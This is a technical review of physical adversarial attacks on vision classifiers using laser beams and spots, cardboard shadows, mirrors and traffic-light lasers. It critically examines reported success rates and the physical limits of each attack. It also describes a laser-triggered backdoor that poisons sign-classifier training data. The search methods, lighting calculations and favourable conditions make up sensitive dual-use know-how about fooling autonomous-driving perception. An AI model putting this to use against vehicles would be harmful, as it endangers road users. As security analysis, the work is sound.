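For their indoor test, Duan and colleagues photographed a banana, a conch shell and a stop sign against a black background. They used three 5-milliwatt laser pointers with wavelengths of 450 nanometres (blue), 532 (green) and 680 (red). They ran the search on each photograph, then reproduced the result with the matching pointer. The attack succeeded every time, and ResNet50's top three labels were similar for the simulated and the real beams. But three objects and three pointers allow at most nine pairings, and they do not report how many photographs they took.

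The black background removed other possible causes of error, but it also gave the beam the strongest possible contrast.

Outdoors, they aimed the laser at a stop sign and achieved a success rate of 77.43%. They don't report the number of photographs, the distance, the time of day or the ambient light. If 77.43% is a correctly rounded share of photographs, the smallest possible total is 226. They also report no error rate for the same sign without the laser, so some of the wrong labels may have had other causes. The ResNet50 they tested was a general ImageNet classifier, not one trained on traffic signs.

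Duan and colleagues present the attack as a way to study vision systems at night and in poor light, conditions they say earlier work often ignored. They acknowledge that the attack is limited in changing scenes and leave that problem to later work.

### Why a beam is hard to see from the side

A laser pointer sends nearly all its light in one direction. A camera beside the beam receives none of that light unless something in the air, such as dust, smoke or water droplets, scatters part of it sideways. *Laser beam imaging from the speckle pattern of the off-axis scattered intensity* (2017) uses this scattering to locate a beam with cameras outside its path.

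Air molecules also scatter light, but very weakly. This scattering is proportional to $1/\lambda^4$, so it is about five times as strong for a 450-nanometre beam as for a 680-nanometre beam of the same power. This may partly explain why Duan and colleagues found the red beam harder to photograph than the other two.

As with a projector, what matters is the ratio between the brightness with and without the added light:

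$$C = 1 + \frac{L_s}{L_b}$$

Here $L_s$ is the light that the beam scatters towards the camera and $L_b$ is the light from whatever is behind it. A black background makes $L_b$ small, and mist or smoke makes $L_s$ large.

A 5-milliwatt green laser pointer emits about 3 lumens, and clean air scatters only about one part in 100,000 of that light per metre. By a rough calculation, a beam 2 millimetres wide, seen from the side, would be roughly 100,000 times dimmer than a white wall in a 500-lux office. Particles in the air can scatter far more light, but Duan and colleagues do not say what the air contained during their tests.

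Their simulation, by contrast, adds the beam at full strength in any scene and allows beams up to 40 pixels wide, about a tenth of the picture's width. If a 400-pixel picture covers 40 centimetres at the beam's distance, a 2-millimetre beam spans only 2 pixels. Haze, overexposure or moving the beam closer to the camera can make it look wider. The 95.1% success rate therefore covers many beams that a pointer would be unlikely to produce in an ordinary scene.

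A spot on a surface is much easier to see than a beam in the air. Matt white paint scatters most of the laser light in all directions, so a camera can record the spot from almost anywhere in front of the sign. The spot also stays in the same place on the sign when the camera moves, as it does on an approaching car. A beam in the air appears to slide across the sign because it is nearer to the camera than the sign is.

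### Ten spots instead of one beam

*Adversarial Laser Spot* replaces the line with a group of small circles, each described by its centre and colour. The physical test used ten green spots, which left 20 numbers to choose, two coordinates for each centre. A mask keeps the spots on the target object.

The researchers chose these numbers with a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. It starts with many random groups of spots and measures the classifier's confidence in the true label for each. It replaces the tenth of the groups that lower this confidence least with copies of the tenth that lower it most. It then mixes the numbers of some groups (crossover, with probability 0.7) and randomly changes others (mutation, with probability 0.1). It repeats the cycle until one group produces a wrong label.

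The digital test again used ResNet50 and 1,000 correctly labelled ImageNet photographs:

| Simulated light | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Spots of random colours | 75.8% | 237.6 |
| Red spots | 82.6% | 204.9 |
| Green spots | 87.7% | 143.0 |
| Blue spots | 78.7% | 241.3 |
| Duan and colleagues' beam | 95.1% | 834.0 |

The spots needed fewer queries than the beam but succeeded less often. These figures are weak evidence about the genetic algorithm, because the method section describes random placement for the digital test and the genetic algorithm for the physical one. The figures also cover groups of 10 to 50 spots. With only 15 spots, the success rate was about 50%.

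Indoors, all 25 physical samples fooled the classifier. Outdoors, the researchers took 108 photographs of a stop sign from three angles. Their percentages match 36 photographs per angle:

| Camera angle | Success rate | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 80.56% | 29 of 36 |
| 30° | 77.78% | 28 of 36 |
| 45° | 41.67% | 15 of 36 |

They conclude that the spots are more robust than Duan and colleagues' beam, which had a success rate of 77.43% outdoors. But one fewer success would have lowered the spots' rate at 0° to 77.78%, and the two groups worked in different places with different cameras.

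The researchers also tested the successful photographs on other networks. AlexNet and DenseNet mislabelled every one, whereas Inception-v3 mislabelled only 3 of the 29 taken from straight ahead. There are no results for these networks on the same sign without spots, so they might have mislabelled it anyway. The spots may not fully explain ResNet50's errors either, because its most common wrong labels outdoors, "park bench" and "lawn mower", suggest that it was responding partly to the surroundings.

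### Can laser spots work in daylight?

*Adversarial Laser Spot* presents its method as the first light-based attack that works in the daytime and says that earlier ones fail completely in well-lit scenes. The paper gives no lux figure to support either claim. Its method is also first only if shadow attacks don't count as light-based, because Zhong and colleagues had already used shadows in daylight.

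The physics gives the claim some support, because a small spot can be very bright. The table below applies the earlier formula for the ratio between lit and unlit areas to a 5-milliwatt green pointer, assuming that the pointer's full 3 lumens reach the spot and spread evenly. *Adversarial Laser Spot* does not give the power of its pointers or the size of its spots, so the table's figures are only illustrative.

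| Spot diameter | Light added | Ratio in an office (500 lux) | Ratio in sunshine (18,000 lux) | Share of a 60 cm stop sign under ten spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 38,200 lux | 77 | 3.1 | 0.3% |
| 2 cm | 9,550 lux | 20 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 5 cm | 1,530 lux | 4.1 | 1.08 | 7% |
| 10 cm | 380 lux | 1.8 | 1.02 | 26% |

In sunshine, a 2-centimetre spot from this pointer stands out more than a one-square-metre picture from a 2,000-lumen projector, where the ratio is only 1.11. But ten such spots cover just 1% of the sign, and enlarging them to 10 centimetres makes them almost invisible. When the sign is far enough away to be only 30 pixels wide in the camera's image, each pixel covers 2 centimetres, so a 1-centimetre spot blends with the unlit paint around it. Small spots can therefore be visible in daylight, but they only affect a classifier that is sensitive to very small changes.

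Later photographs show that a pointer can mark a sign from more than 30 metres away. For *LaserGuider*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 676 pictures of real signs on Chinese streets with a red, green or blue laser spot projected from that distance. The photographer stood 5 to 30 metres from the sign. The researchers note that the spot looks more transparent in stronger natural light.

Xu and colleagues used the spots for a different kind of attack, a backdoor. They added simulated spots to 5% of a classifier's training images and relabelled those images "stop and yield". The trained classifier then gave that label to 90.5% to 95.3% of the real signs with a matching spot, depending on its colour. A classifier trained on clean images never did so, which shows that the high success rates came from the altered training data. The comparison is not a direct test of *Adversarial Laser Spot*,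 because it does not measure how often the clean classifier gave other wrong labels.

The simulated spots that worked best in training were large and partly transparent. The red and green ones were a third as wide as the sign, with opacities of 35% and 24%. People can easily notice a spot of that size, which is one reason studies such as *Invisible Reflections* (2024) use infrared lasers instead.

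### Steering the beam as a car approaches

The view from a moving car keeps changing, and running the search again for each new view takes too long. Sun, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Embodied Laser Attack*, measured average search times of 7 to 19 seconds for Duan and colleagues' method. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 100 metres in 7 seconds.

One laser attack does most of its computation in advance. A fixed camera watches the approaching car, and a small neural network uses the car's position to estimate how the road sign looks to the car's camera. A second network then chooses the beam's angle, width and colour. It was trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which successful beams earned a reward. Each decision takes about 0.2 seconds and requires no response from the target classifier.

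Sun and colleagues tested the methods in a driving simulator with 100 video frames for each of four signs. They allowed light only on the sign itself:

| Sign | Duan and colleagues | *Adversarial Laser Spot* | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 7% | 5% | 60% |
| Speed limit 60 | 1% | 0% | 33% |
| Speed limit 90 | 15% | 17% | 76% |
| Stop | 6% | 1% | 40% |

The two older methods score far below their published digital success rates. They could no longer light the background, they received no feedback during the attack, and the classifier had been trained on these particular signs. Because these conditions all changed at once, the comparison cannot show which mattered most. Still, a 95.1% success rate on ImageNet photographs is clearly a poor predictor of success on a moving traffic sign.

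Sun and colleagues also used expectation over transformation to find a single fixed beam. This beam averaged 19% success against three classifiers not used to tune either beam, compared with 50% for the steered beam. A single plain stripe has too few adjustable features to work for every view.

The researchers also filmed a person holding a stop sign in five outdoor settings, taking 100 frames in each. The attack's success rate was 44% to 52% in four of the clips and 68% in the one filmed at night. They appear to have added the beam to the videos in software, so the results show how the method performs on real backgrounds, but not whether a real laser would be visible in them.

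### Lasers aimed at traffic lights and cameras

A traffic light is a better target than a painted sign because it contains a reflector. In *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks* (2024), Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues shone lasers into an older type of traffic light with an ordinary bulb. The reflector behind the bulb scattered the laser light, which made an unlit lamp appear to be on.

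Visible 5-milliwatt lasers could make all three recognition models read a green traffic light as some form of red. Only one model, from the Apollo driving platform, read a red light as green. The tests were indoors at 50 lux. Bhupathiraju and colleagues warn that the required laser power might rise in proportion to the ambient light. In that case, sunshine of 18,000 lux could require up to 360 times as much power.

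A laser aimed directly at the camera needs no surface or particles to redirect its light. In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) sent timed laser pulses into a camera's lens to lay a coloured stripe over the image of a traffic light. In a road test, the operator stood 40 to 80 metres from a car moving at up to 20 kilometres an hour. The attack caused red lights to be recognised as green in 16 of 38 trials and green lights as red in 9 of 50. It succeeded more often with the laser inside the car, which removed the difficulty of keeping it aimed at a small, moving lens. Yan and colleagues warn that a laser of this power can injure the eyes of people in the car.

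## How does a shadow mislead a classifier?

A shadow removes light from part of a scene, and it is darkest when one strong source, such as the Sun, supplies most of the light. Projectors and lasers, by contrast, add light, so their effect is weaker in strong daylight. Zhong and colleagues first drew simulated triangular shadows on pictures of traffic signs, searching for ones that fooled a classifier. They then cast such shadows on real signs with a piece of cardboard.

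### A triangle of lower lightness

The simulation uses a colour system called LAB, which describes each pixel by its lightness (L), its position between green and red (A) and its position between blue and yellow (B). For every pixel inside both the triangle and the outline of the sign, the software multiplies the lightness by the shadow coefficient $k$ and leaves the other two values alone:

$$(L,\, A,\, B) \;\to\; (kL,\, A,\, B)$$

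It then converts the picture back to red, green and blue values. At $k = 0.43$, the lightness of white lettering drops from 90 out of 100 to about 39, which makes it dark grey.

The value 0.43 comes from 400 photographs of real shadows. Zhong and colleagues found that shaded areas had, on average, 0.43 times the lightness of unshaded ones, 0.99 times the A value and 0.90 times the B value. Real shadows therefore mainly change lightness. The small change in B is probably a shift towards blue, since the blue sky still lights shaded surfaces outdoors. Because $k$ varied widely between photographs, the researchers start by casting an arbitrary shadow on a real sign to measure $k$ there.

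### How a swarm finds the corners

Particle swarm optimisation chooses the triangle's six coordinates with a group of candidate triangles, called particles:

1. The software creates the particles at random. Each has a velocity, which is the step by which its six numbers will change.
2. It draws each particle's shadow on the picture and asks the classifier for its confidence in the true label.
3. It records the triangle that has given the lowest confidence so far, both for each particle and for the whole swarm.
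4. It adjusts each particle's velocity towards these two best triangles, then moves the particle.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the classifier chooses a wrong label or the allowed rounds run out. If the search fails, it starts again with new particles, for up to five runs in total.

The usual rule for step 4 is

$$v \leftarrow w\,v + c_1 r_1\,(p - x) + c_2 r_2\,(g - x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + v$$

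Here $x$ is the particle's current position, $v$ its velocity, $p$ its own best position and $g$ the swarm's best. The factor $w$ sets how much of the old velocity carries over, $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the strength of the pulls toward $p$ and $g$, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1.

Suppose a corner lies 10 pixels from the left edge and has just moved 2 pixels to the right. Its own best position was 8 and the swarm's best is 20. If $w$ is 0.5 and the pull toward each best position covers half the distance to it, the corner next moves $1 - 1 + 5 = 5$ pixels, to 15. If the new triangle is worse than the old one, the greedy search that Duan and colleagues used for laser beams would reject the move. A swarm accepts it, so it can escape from a position that no small change improves.

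Zhong and colleagues also tried to estimate gradients from the classifier's outputs, a common black-box method known as zeroth-order optimisation. It raises and lowers one number by a small amount $h$ and compares the results:

$$\text{slope} \approx \frac{f_y(\theta + h e_i) - f_y(\theta - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $e_i$ means that only the $i$-th number changes. This works badly for a shadow with a hard edge, because each pixel is either inside the triangle or outside it. If the small change moves the edge across no pixel, the two pictures are identical and the slope is zero. If the edge does cross a pixel, the confidence jumps. A jump of 0.04 with $h = 0.01$ pixels gives a slope of 2 per pixel, as though moving the corner by half a pixel could remove all the classifier's confidence. The researchers saw estimates vanish and explode in this way, and thought that these on-off changes and the whole-pixel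 coordinates were the likely causes.

Gradient estimates can work for smoother changes in light. *Natural Light Can Also Be Dangerous* (2024) used them to attack traffic-sign classifiers with simulated sunlight and flashlights. A small change in the simulator's settings probably makes a small change in the picture.

### Success falls as the shadow fades

For the digital test, Zhong and colleagues attacked the sign classifiers LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. They searched for a separate shadow for every test picture and repeated the whole test at 12 values of $k$, six of which appear here:

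| $k$ | Success on LISA | Success on GTSRB | Average queries, LISA | Average queries, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100.00% | 97.37% | 27 | 98 |
| 0.30 | 99.73% | 95.14% | 38 | 113 |
| 0.43 | 98.23% | 90.47% | 91 | 127 |
| 0.50 | 96.04% | 87.15% | 137 | 156 |
| 0.60 | 88.81% | 80.36% | 196 | 232 |
| 0.70 | 72.71% | 66.73% | 293 | 343 |

The query counts cover only successful attacks. On LISA, the success rate fell by 4 percentage points between $k = 0.20$ and $k = 0.50$, then by 23 more by $k = 0.70$. Even at $k = 0.70$, where the shadow removes only 30% of the lightness, it fooled both classifiers on about two thirds of the pictures or more. The tests did not go above $k = 0.70$. At $k = 1$ there is no shadow, and the classifiers got at most 1% of ordinary test pictures wrong, so the success rate must fall steeply somewhere between 0.70 and 1.

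The LISA percentages match a test set of 733 pictures, with the attack succeeding on 720 of them at $k = 0.43$. The researchers left out pictures in which the sign's average L value was below 120, because those signs were already in shadow or poorly lit, so the success rates apply to signs in reasonably good light. They evidently used the 0-to-255 scale common in image software, on which 120 is a lightness of about 47 out of 100.

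More complicated shapes work slightly better. In a separate comparison, polygons with nine edges raised the success rate on GTSRB from 90.80% to 97.59%. The researchers kept to triangles because complicated shadows look unnatural and are harder to cast. Running the search 100 times instead of five added a few percentage points at most, so the main limit on the attack is its use of a single triangle.

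### How much light must the card block?

The link between $k$ and real lighting depends on how lightness is defined. The international lighting commission (CIE) chose a scale from 0 for black to 100 for white that roughly matches human vision. For all but very dark surfaces it is

$$L = 116\,Y^{1/3} - 16$$

where $Y$ is relative luminance, the light coming from the surface as a share of the light from a perfect white surface in full light. The cube root makes lightness fall more slowly than the light itself.

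Suppose a sign has a relative luminance of 0.5 in full light, and direct sun supplies 80% of that light. A card that blocks the sun but very little of the sky reduces the luminance to 0.1. Lightness falls from 76 to 38, so $k$ is about 0.5. If haze or cloud reduces the sun's share to 10%, the card reduces the luminance only to 0.45 and the lightness to 73. Then $k$ is about 0.96, well outside the range Zhong and colleagues tested.

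| Share of the light that the card blocks | Luminance in shadow | Lightness in shadow | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.075 | 33 | 0.43 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 38 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 57 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0.375 | 68 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 73 | 0.96 |

For this surface, the card must block at least 57% of the light to bring $k$ down to 0.70. This figure depends on the paint. Blocking 80% of the light gives a $k$ of about 0.52 on bright white paint with a luminance of 0.9, but 0.41 on dark paint with a luminance of 0.1. The simulation's use of a single $k$ for the whole sign is therefore an approximation.

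Under an overcast sky, the card has no direct sunlight to block. Light reaches the sign from every part of the sky, and the card blocks only the light coming from directly behind it. By a rough calculation, a 30-centimetre square card one metre in front of a sign blocks about 3% of evenly spread light. That gives a $k$ of 0.99, and the slight darkening has no clear edge.

Several light sources have a similar effect. With two equally strong lamps in different places, the card casts two shadows. Where these don't overlap, each still receives half the light, and $k$ is 0.75. With four equal lamps, $k$ is 0.89. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge both problems and conclude that the attack needs one strong source.

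### Real shadows outdoors and in a stairwell

For their physical tests, the researchers used expectation over transformation and added a second stage. Once the first search had found a triangle that produced a wrong label, a second search maximised the average confidence in that label. This was meant to keep the error the same from frame to frame, so that a system that takes a majority vote over many frames would still get the sign wrong.

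The outdoor test used one US "speed limit 25" sign in daylight. Zhong and colleagues shaded it with cardboard and filmed 220 frames while moving the camera towards it. The classifier mislabelled every frame, and labelled 211 of them (95.91%) as "speed limit 35". The researchers drew the box around the sign by hand in each frame before running the classifier, so the test did not show whether a car's own software would find and crop the sign in the same way.

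This is strong evidence that one shadow can keep fooling the classifier as the distance changes, but it comes from one sign, one shadow and one approach. The 220 frames are not independent trials, because neighbouring frames of a video look much alike. The researchers also don't report a matching video of the unshaded sign, although the classifier's 99.6% accuracy on ordinary test pictures suggests that few of the errors would probably have happened without the shadow.

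For the indoor tests they replaced the sun with a flashlight in a dark stairwell and filmed 100 frames of each of four signs:

| Speed limit on the sign | Most frequent error | Frames with this error | Frames with any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Read as 35 | 93 | 100 |
| 25 | Read as 35 | 88 | 100 |
| 45 | Read as "signal ahead" | 76 | 100 |
| 35 | Read as 30 | 71 | 95 |

A dark stairwell with a single lamp is close to ideal for this attack, since almost nothing lights the shaded area.

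In sunlight, the card also has to be fairly close to the sign, where people may notice it, because the shadow's edge blurs with distance. The Sun is about half a degree wide in the sky, so the blur grows by about 9 millimetres for every metre between the card and the sign. These classifiers use pictures only 32 pixels wide, in which each pixel covers about 2 centimetres of a 60-centimetre sign. At one metre the blur is smaller than a pixel and hardly matters, but at five metres it spans more than two pixels and a small triangle loses its shape.

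### A shadow timed to the Sun

A fixed card's shadow moves as the Sun crosses the sky. Zhong and colleagues realised that a card could therefore stay in place all day but fool the classifier only at a chosen time, such as the morning rush hour. They tested this entirely in simulation, with pictures of eight German speed limit signs. The simulated signs faced south at a latitude of 45 degrees, with a card one metre in front of each. The software calculated the Sun's position and drew the shadow for every second from 8:25 to 8:35, with 8:30 as the target time.

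The attack worked on all eight signs, for dozens of seconds to several minutes. In the one case described in detail, the classifier identified a "30" sign correctly until 8:28:07. It then classified the sign as "80" for two minutes and as "20" for another 46 seconds, and was correct again after 8:30:52.

These short periods are consistent with how fast the shadow moves. At an equinox, the shadow in this set-up would slide sideways by about 1.7 centimetres a minute at 8:30, or about 4.6 centimetres during the attack on the "30" sign, which is less than a tenth of the width of a 60-centimetre sign.

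The researchers expected the attack to recur at the same time on later days if the weather stayed the same, but the Sun's path also changes with the season. Around an equinox, the Sun's height at noon changes by about 0.4 degrees a day, which would move this shadow up or down by roughly 2 centimetres a day. The card would probably need adjusting after a few days. Near midsummer or midwinter, the path changes much more slowly, and the same card might work for longer.

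### Do shadows fool other classifiers?

Later groups have reused the attack, though mostly on stored pictures. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (Etim, 2024) applied it to five US signs from Google Street View, using edge detection to outline each sign automatically. LISA-CNN mislabelled all five, with confidence scores of 78% to 94%. The pictures came from outside the original dataset, but the classifier was the same.

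Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, ran the original attack code on networks they had retrained with simulated shadows and extra edge information. They took their figures for undefended networks from Zhong and colleagues, so they did not independently check the attack's main reported success rates.

How easily an attack succeeds depends a good deal on the classifier. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, 2024) used printed patterns instead of shadows, and found two standard sign classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, much easier to fool than general-purpose networks. When a camera moved towards an altered stop sign, LISA-CNN gave the attackers' chosen label in every frame. A network trained on the same US signs but with a spatial transformer, a component that learns to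 straighten and zoom the picture before classification, never gave that label. But the same design trained on German signs gave the chosen label in every frame of one test.

*Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also found that networks with spatial transformers resisted shadows best. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) tested two newer classifiers on shaded GTSRB images. The accuracy of YOLOv5-cls fell from 94.88% to 55.82%, and that of ViT-small from 96.20% to 23.12%. Shadows remain a serious problem for larger and more recent networks, but the damage varies among them, and the attack success rates above 90% were measured on two unusually weak classifiers.

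The attack can be used on images other than signs. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) applies it to ImageNet pictures and notes that the swarm search takes so much computing that attackers typically run it in advance.

### One shadow for a whole approach

A car's camera captures a sign many times as the car approaches, so a single misclassified frame may do little harm. In *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) therefore searched for one shadow that would fool the classifier across a sequence of 30 GTSRB frames of the same sign. They used a genetic algorithm instead of a swarm search, and varied the shadow's depth from $k = 0.3$ to $k = 0.9$ as well as its shape.

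The search had two goals. One was to lower the classifier's confidence in the true label. The other was to change the attention map of a second network, which shows the parts of the picture that most influence that network. Adding this second goal raised the success rate at every threshold:

| Frames that must be wrong | Triangles, classifier score only | Triangles, with attention map | Four-sided shadows, with attention map |
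|---|---|---|---|
| At least 17 of 30 | 65.7% | 84.2% | 87.5% |
| At least 27 of 30 | 50.6% | 64.2% | 68.3% |
| At least 29 of 30 | 40.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |

A triangular shadow could defeat a majority vote in 84.2% of the series, but it fooled the classifier on nearly every picture in only about half of the series. Fooling the classifier across a series is harder than fooling it on one picture.

These tests were digital, and they simulated the shadow unrealistically. The researchers cropped every frame to the sign and enlarged it to the same size, then made the shadow grow from 60% to 100% of its full size over the series. A fixed card would shade almost the same part of a real sign throughout a few seconds' approach, so its shadow should stay the same size in the cropped frames. The results show that a search can handle a series of views, but they don't measure how well a real card would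 work.

### Bright stripes inside a shadow

A shadow on the road can also mislead a lane detector. Lane detectors detect long bright lines on a darker surface, and sunlight passing through two slots in a canopy can make such lines inside the canopy's shadow. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) calls these false markings "negative shadows".

The researchers described each stripe by its width, length, angle and distance from the real marking, and used a genetic algorithm to find stripes that fooled three lane detectors. All three made errors with stripes that were about as wide as real markings (6 to 36 centimetres), more than 10 metres long and angled less than 15 degrees from the lane. They also tested the stripes on a driver-assistance system, and in one run on a private site the car left its lane.

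In one experiment, between 211 and 403 of 2,000 simulated stripes fooled each detector. The researchers then reduced the contrast inside each successful stripe and left the rest of the picture alone, which removed the false lane in 99.3%, 99.1% and 84.4% of cases, depending on the detector. The same adjustment to another patch of road removed it in only 18.1%, 4.3% and 1.5%. The detectors were therefore responding to the bright stripe, and anything that brightens the surrounding shadow should weaken the attack.

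The same study tested whether people notice the stripes, which few studies of light attacks have done. Sixty people watched simulated driving videos and pressed a key when something seemed abnormal. They missed the stripes in 80% of trials in clear weather and 85% on a wet road. In clear-weather videos without stripes, they pressed no key in 86% of trials, so the stripes prompted few extra key presses. The simulated cars moved at no more than about 10 kilometres an hour in the videos with stripes, and the test did not measure whether people would notice the canopy.

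Sunlight is suitable for only a small fraction of daylight hours. The researchers checked five years of solar records for five US cities and counted the times when direct sunlight was strong enough and the shadow reached at least 25 metres. Depending on the city, both conditions were met for 2% to 4% of daylight hours with a canopy 5 metres high, and for 9% to 17% with one 10 metres high.

Even these figures may be too high. A horizontal slot casts a stripe only as long as the slot, however far away the shadow falls when the Sun is low. The stripe's edges also blur with distance. After 20 metres, the blur is nearly 19 centimetres wide, which is wider than the 12-centimetre slots the researchers cut for their outdoor run.

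## How does reflected sunlight mislead a classifier?

A mirror can add sunlight to a sign, whereas a shadow attack blocks it from part of the sign. Wang, Yao and colleagues used this idea in their Reflected Light Attack (RFLA), which they presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2023. They put a sheet of coloured transparent plastic and a paper cut-out in front of a mirror, so that the reflected sunlight formed a coloured shape on the target.

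### Shapes drawn on a circle

The software draws every shape from points on a circle. It chooses a centre $(x, y)$, a radius $r$ and an angle $a_1$, which give the first corner:

$$x_1 = x + r\sin a_1, \qquad y_1 = y + r\cos a_1$$

The second corner lies directly opposite, at $(2x - x_1,\; 2y - y_1)$, and the two points make a line. Another angle adds a third corner to make a triangle, and the point opposite that corner completes a rectangle. One more angle is enough for a pentagon or a hexagon. Zhong and colleagues let the corners of their shadows move freely, which would require complicated rules to keep shapes with more corners sensible. Using a circle avoids those rules but allows fewer shapes. Every triangle has a right angle, because two of its corners lie at opposite ends of a diameter.

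Four more numbers set the fill: red, green, blue and an opacity $\alpha$. A line therefore takes eight numbers, a triangle or rectangle nine, and a pentagon or hexagon ten. According to the appendix to *RFLA*, $\alpha$ is at most 0.7, except for lines, where it is always 1.

A particle swarm search sets all these numbers together. Each particle moves towards the best shapes found so far, as usual, but also towards the circle whose shapes do best overall. With 50 circles and 50 shapes on each, one round takes 2,500 queries. The search can run for up to 200 rounds, so the upper limit is about 500,000 queries per image, far above the dozens or hundreds that the shadow attack typically needed. Wang and colleagues don't report an average. Many searches probably end in the first round, since the software stops at the first wrong label and even random white triangles fooled the classifiers on 81.5%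 of images.

### Near-perfect scores on stored pictures

Wang and colleagues attacked six ImageNet networks with 1,000 images. They also attacked two sign classifiers with 200 pictures of stop signs, using a mask to keep the shape on the sign.

| Shape | ImageNet, average of six networks | Stop signs, LISA classifier | Stop signs, GTSRB classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 77.9% | not tested | not tested |
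| Triangle | 97.98% | 68.5% | 100% |
| Rectangle | 99.23% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Pentagon | 99.38% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Hexagon | 99.53% | 97.5% | 100% |

Shapes with more corners may do better simply because they are bigger, as Wang and colleagues suggest for the LISA results. The radius can reach 0.4 times the shorter side of the picture. On a square picture, the largest triangle then covers 16% of the area, the largest rectangle 32% and the largest hexagon about 42%. A hexagon that large can hide much of the object.

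With reflected sunlight, LISA-CNN was harder to fool than the other sign classifier, the reverse of the shadow tests. All 200 pictures in the sunlight tests show the same kind of sign, so the rates may not apply to other signs.

The shapes worked much less well on networks not used in the search. Triangles tuned on ResNeXt50 fooled the other five networks on 37.9% of images on average, and hexagons on 50.7%. Triangles tuned on SqueezeNet fooled the others on only 16.9%. SqueezeNet was also the easiest of the six to attack directly. This may explain the poor transfer, because the search stops as soon as the label changes, so an easily fooled network yields a shape only just strong enough to fool it.

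### Six printed pictures in real light

For the physical test, Wang and colleagues printed six randomly chosen images, and all six prints were still classified correctly. They computed a rectangle for each digital image with ResNet50 as the target, then reproduced it on the print with reflected light. They used seven coloured sheets and plain white light. The light a sheet reflects differs in colour from the sheet itself, so they measured the reflected colours and searched only among those.

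Six prints in eight colours gave 48 photographs per light source, taken from two metres away:

| Light source | ResNet50 | VGG16 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 81.25% (39 of 48) | 81.25% | 81.25% |
| Flashlight | 87.5% (42 of 48) | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Three photographs separate the two light sources, which is too small a gap to show that the flashlight works better.

More surprisingly, real reflected light fooled all three networks equally often. In the digital tests, rectangles tuned on ResNet50 had fooled VGG16 on 43.8% of images and DenseNet121 on 44.8%, and both rates nearly doubled with real light. Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack transfers well between models. But any bright patch on these six prints might have confused all three networks, whatever its shape and position. A control with the same light in a random place could have settled this, but the paper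 doesn't report one.

They also photographed a real stop sign under reflected light. In the four examples they show, the GTSRB classifier labeled it "speed limit 30", "yield" or "road work". They give no success rate for the sign.

### Why a mirror works in sunshine

Bright daylight overpowers flashlights as well as projectors. In *SwitchPatch* (2025), which uses coloured flashlights to activate a printed patch, the attack's success rate was close to zero in strong sunlight. Light reflected from a mirror, by contrast, brightens and dims with the sunlight.

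In the image-formation equation $g = V\mathcal{M}(f) + b$, the mirror's light replaces the projector term $V\mathcal{M}(f)$. Sunlight from the mirror and sunlight from the sky meet the same paint, so the mirror multiplies each colour reading by a ratio:

$$g_c = C_c\, b_c, \qquad C_c = 1 + \frac{\rho\,\tau_c\,D}{E}$$

Here $c$ is red, green or blue, $\rho$ is the share of light that the mirror reflects, and $\tau_c$ is the share of that colour that the plastic sheet lets through ($\tau_c = 1$ without a sheet). $E$ is the light already on the sign, and $D$ is the light direct sunlight would deliver at the reflected beam's angle, both in lux. The formula ignores the slight difference in colour between sunlight and skylight.

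Suppose a sunlit sign receives 18,000 lux, 80% of it directly from the Sun, so $D$ is 14,400 lux. If a mirror reflects 90% of the light and its beam arrives at the same angle as the direct sunlight, it adds 12,960 lux, and the ratio $C$ is 1.72. The 2,000-lumen projector spread over one square metre reached 1.11. On a day five times as bright, the projector's ratio drops to 1.02, but the mirror's stays at 1.72 because $D$ and $E$ grow by the same factor.

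The next case adds a red sheet in front of the mirror, assumed to pass 80% of red light and 5% of green and blue. The table also includes a sign in shade on the same day, lit only by 3,600 lux from the sky, and a sign on a cloudy day. The cloudy-day figure is 7,000 lux, the level at which *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested its own attack.

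| Sign | Light already on it | Plain mirror | Red sheet: red reading | Red sheet: green and blue readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full sun | 18,000 lux | 1.72 | 1.58 | 1.04 |
| In shade on a sunny day | 3,600 lux | 4.6 | 3.9 | 1.18 |
| Under cloud | 7,000 lux | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |

The best target is therefore a shaded sign on a sunny day. A sign in full sun is harder to attack. With a typical camera, the ratio of 1.72 in full sun raises a pixel value from 100 to only about 128, whereas the ratio of 4.6 in shade raises it to about 200. White paint in full sun may also already be near the camera's maximum. Wang and colleagues do not say whether their prints were in sun or shade, so their 81.25% result could come from either.

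### Direct sun, a clear path and dry air

Under an overcast sky, the mirror reflects only a patch of grey cloud. By a rough calculation, a 30-centimetre square mirror two metres away would add about 1% to the light on the sign. Wang and colleagues concede that the attack is hard to keep effective in fog and rain. They suggest using a more penetrating lamp in such weather, but this would bring back the daylight limit that the mirror was meant to avoid.

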